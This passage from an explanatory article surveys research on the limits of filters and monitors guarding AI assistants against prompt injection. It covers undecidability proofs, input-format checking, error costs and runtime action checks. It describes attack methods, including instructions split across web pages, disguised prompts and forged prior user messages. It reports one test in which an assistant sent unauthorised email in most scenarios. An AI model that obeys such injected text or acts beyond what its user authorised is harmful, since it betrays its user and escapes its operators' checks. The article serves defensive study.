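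The researchers concede that the model in their main proof is contrived, because it is designed to look for hidden puzzles in its prompts. Their theorem rules out a low-compute filtering method that works for every possible model, but it doesn't prove that any commercial assistant lacks a good low-compute filter. They argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. Some assistants can already read encodings or long documents that their filters can't handle, which is a milder form of the same mismatch between model and filter.

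The theorem concerns filters without full access to the model, so it does not cover probes. It also does not cover a filter that uses as much computation as the assistant, although the operator would then need a reason to trust the filter more than the assistant.

### Formats simple enough to check

Besides computing power, the format of the input limits what a filter can check. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) argue in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* that a program can check its input reliably only if the format is simple enough to recognise exactly. They treat the valid inputs as a language with a grammar, and rank grammars by how powerful a program must be to check inputs against them.

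A date written as eight digits is easy to check, because the checker needs only a small, fixed amount of memory. Nested brackets are harder, because the checker has to remember how many are open. Basic regular expressions, which many blocklists use, can't do this for unlimited nesting. With the most powerful grammars, no checker can give a correct answer for every input.

Complex formats also make it hard to ensure that two programs interpret the same input identically. An algorithm can determine whether two simple grammars accept exactly the same texts, but no algorithm can do so in general for more powerful grammars. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* describes a website certificate that listed several names. One program read only the first name, but Internet Explorer also accepted the certificate for two banks listed after it. MySpace's filter and Internet Explorer's XSS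 Filter failed because of similar disagreements with browsers. In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues identify such disagreements and inadequate checking as the two common patterns behind input-handling bugs.

For databases, Sassaman and colleagues recommend defining a small, safe subset of SQL for each application and rejecting everything else. A recipe site that only searches by author needs very few forms of query, which a program can recognise exactly. The designer has to decide in advance what the site needs, but doesn't have to predict attacks.

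The group discusses file formats, network protocols and programming languages, not English. Amer and colleagues apply the same ranking to ordinary text only for rules about wording, such as banned phrases, which a simple program can enforce perfectly. A program that enforces such a rule perfectly can still miss injected instructions, because a CV can include a request for a high rating in words that no list contains.

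### What the proofs say about error rates

None of these theorems predicts how often a filter will fail in use. Amer and colleagues show that even for an undecidable rule, a filter could block every forbidden text and wrongly block less than one harmless text in a million. It would pass a long list of common harmless texts and block everything else. There is no general method for building such a list, but its existence means that undecidability sets no minimum on the average error.

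Attackers don't choose texts at random, so a low average may not protect anyone. If a share *α* of uses comes from attackers, each succeeds with probability *σ*, and a success costs at least *λ*, the average loss per use is at least *ασλ*. Suppose one use in 10,000 is an attack, half the attacks succeed, and each success costs £10,000:

0.0001 × 0.5 × £10,000 = £0.50

The filter could score very well on ordinary traffic and still cost its operator 50p per use. The same calculation applies to decidable rules. Its most important input is the attacker's success rate, which has to come from adaptive tests rather than a theorem about undecidability.

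### Which results apply to injected instructions

Glukhov et al. and Ball et al. wrote mainly about users who want forbidden answers, but some of their reasoning also applies when an outsider plants instructions in a document. The disguise Ball et al. describe doesn't depend on who supplies the text, so it could hide an injected instruction from a filter, but only if the model behind the filter can unlock it.

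Glukhov and colleagues also describe users who request harmless pieces of a forbidden program separately and then assemble them. *The Devil is in the Context* describes a similar injection, in which an attacker splits an instruction between two web pages and the agent combines the parts. A filter that checks each page separately may find nothing wrong with either. However, Glukhov and colleagues' proof about coded answers covers only output, so it does not establish a limit for filters that inspect incoming documents.

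Amer and colleagues prove that detecting prompt injection is undecidable for an idealised reader that carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They caution that an assistant is not such a reader just because it sometimes obeys the documents it reads. Rice's theorem alone therefore does not show that detecting prompt injection is undecidable for real assistants.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, address injection directly. They ask how well anyone could determine from a model's internal state whether text came from a trusted source. With equal amounts of trusted and untrusted text, the lowest possible error rate is

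½(1 − *TV*)

*TV* measures how different the two sets of internal states are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If *TV* were 0.9, even the best possible method would be wrong 5% of the time. The researchers conclude that no defence operating only inside such a model can guarantee that rewording or re-encoding an outsider's text won't change which actions the model authorises.

The proof assumes that the model's internal states for text from different sources overlap. The same word starts with the same representation whoever wrote it, but later layers also use its position and surroundings, and could in principle separate the sources completely. Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can outweigh its label, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't show how large the overlap is in any particular product. Pant and colleagues exclude systems in which separate software authorises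 the actions.

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved a limit on defences that rewrite prompts, and checked the proof with the proof checker Lean. The theorem considers prompts that range gradually from safe to unsafe. If a defence leaves every safe prompt unchanged, and its output changes gradually as the prompt does, it must also leave unchanged a prompt exactly on the safety threshold. It therefore can't make every prompt strictly safe. The paper's subtitle is about why prompt-injection defences fail, but the theorem doesn't cover a classifier that blocks or passes each text, because such a classifier switches abruptly between the two. The researchers also exclude blocklists and output filters.

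### The same words from a manager and a stranger

A filter that receives only the text cannot distinguish some attacks from legitimate requests, even with unlimited computing power. *The Devil is in the Context* gives the example of an email asking for details of a company's planned share sale, which may be legitimate from a colleague and an attack from someone else. The user's task matters too. If a document contains a line asking the reader to send a report to a certain address, an agent asked to summarise the document should treat the line as content, but an agent asked to carry out the document's instructions should follow it.

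Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) formalize this problem as a theorem in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The approval may be real, or an attacker may have invented it. If the agent has the same information in both cases, it must pay with the same probability *p*. Its chance of paying the attacker is *p* and its chance of refusing the genuine request is 1 − *p*, so the two add up to 1. For example, an agent that pays the attacker 20% of the time refuses 80% of genuine requests.

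The proof doesn't depend on how the agent works, so a human clerk with the same information would face the same choice. The theorem no longer applies if the clerk can phone the department head, or the agent can check an approval record, and get information that differs between the two cases. The researchers don't prove that every product will face such cases. They argue informally that attackers can invent more kinds of false context than any set of checks will cover.

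They also tested two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard on 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In each pair, one email claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, and the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. The classifiers' AUROC scores were 0.43 and 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Meta didn't design the classifiers for this task, and none of the emails tried to override earlier instructions. The result shows that it is hard to tell from the text alone whether a claim of permission is true.

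In another test, the user had not authorised the assistant to send any email. An attacking model had the assistant's standing instructions and could revise its message up to 15 times in each of three attempts. It made Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 send an email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised messages. Most often, it forged an earlier message from the user. A search of the user's sent mail might have exposed the forgery, but the assistant had no way to check.

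### Checking an action against a rule

Ordinary code can often enforce a rule about actions without judging anyone's intentions. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must stay within a refund limit. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine in advance, for every possible program, whether it will obey the limit. But code can check each refund just before the agent issues it, without reading the customer's email. If the limit is £100 per customer and the agent has already refunded £60, the code blocks another refund of £50.

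Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can block every violation without blocking any permitted action if it sees each action before it happens, can stop it, and has a rule that a program can evaluate from the actions so far. CaMeL's policy checks use the same principle.

The guarantee covers only the rule. A fraudulent refund of £40 is within the limit, so the code allows it. If the rule forbids sending misleading summaries, the monitor has to judge the text and has the same difficulty as any other filter. Labels like CaMeL's don't settle every case either, because an attacker may be an employee or have access to a source the system trusts. *The Devil is in the Context* concludes that a classifier still has to judge those cases.
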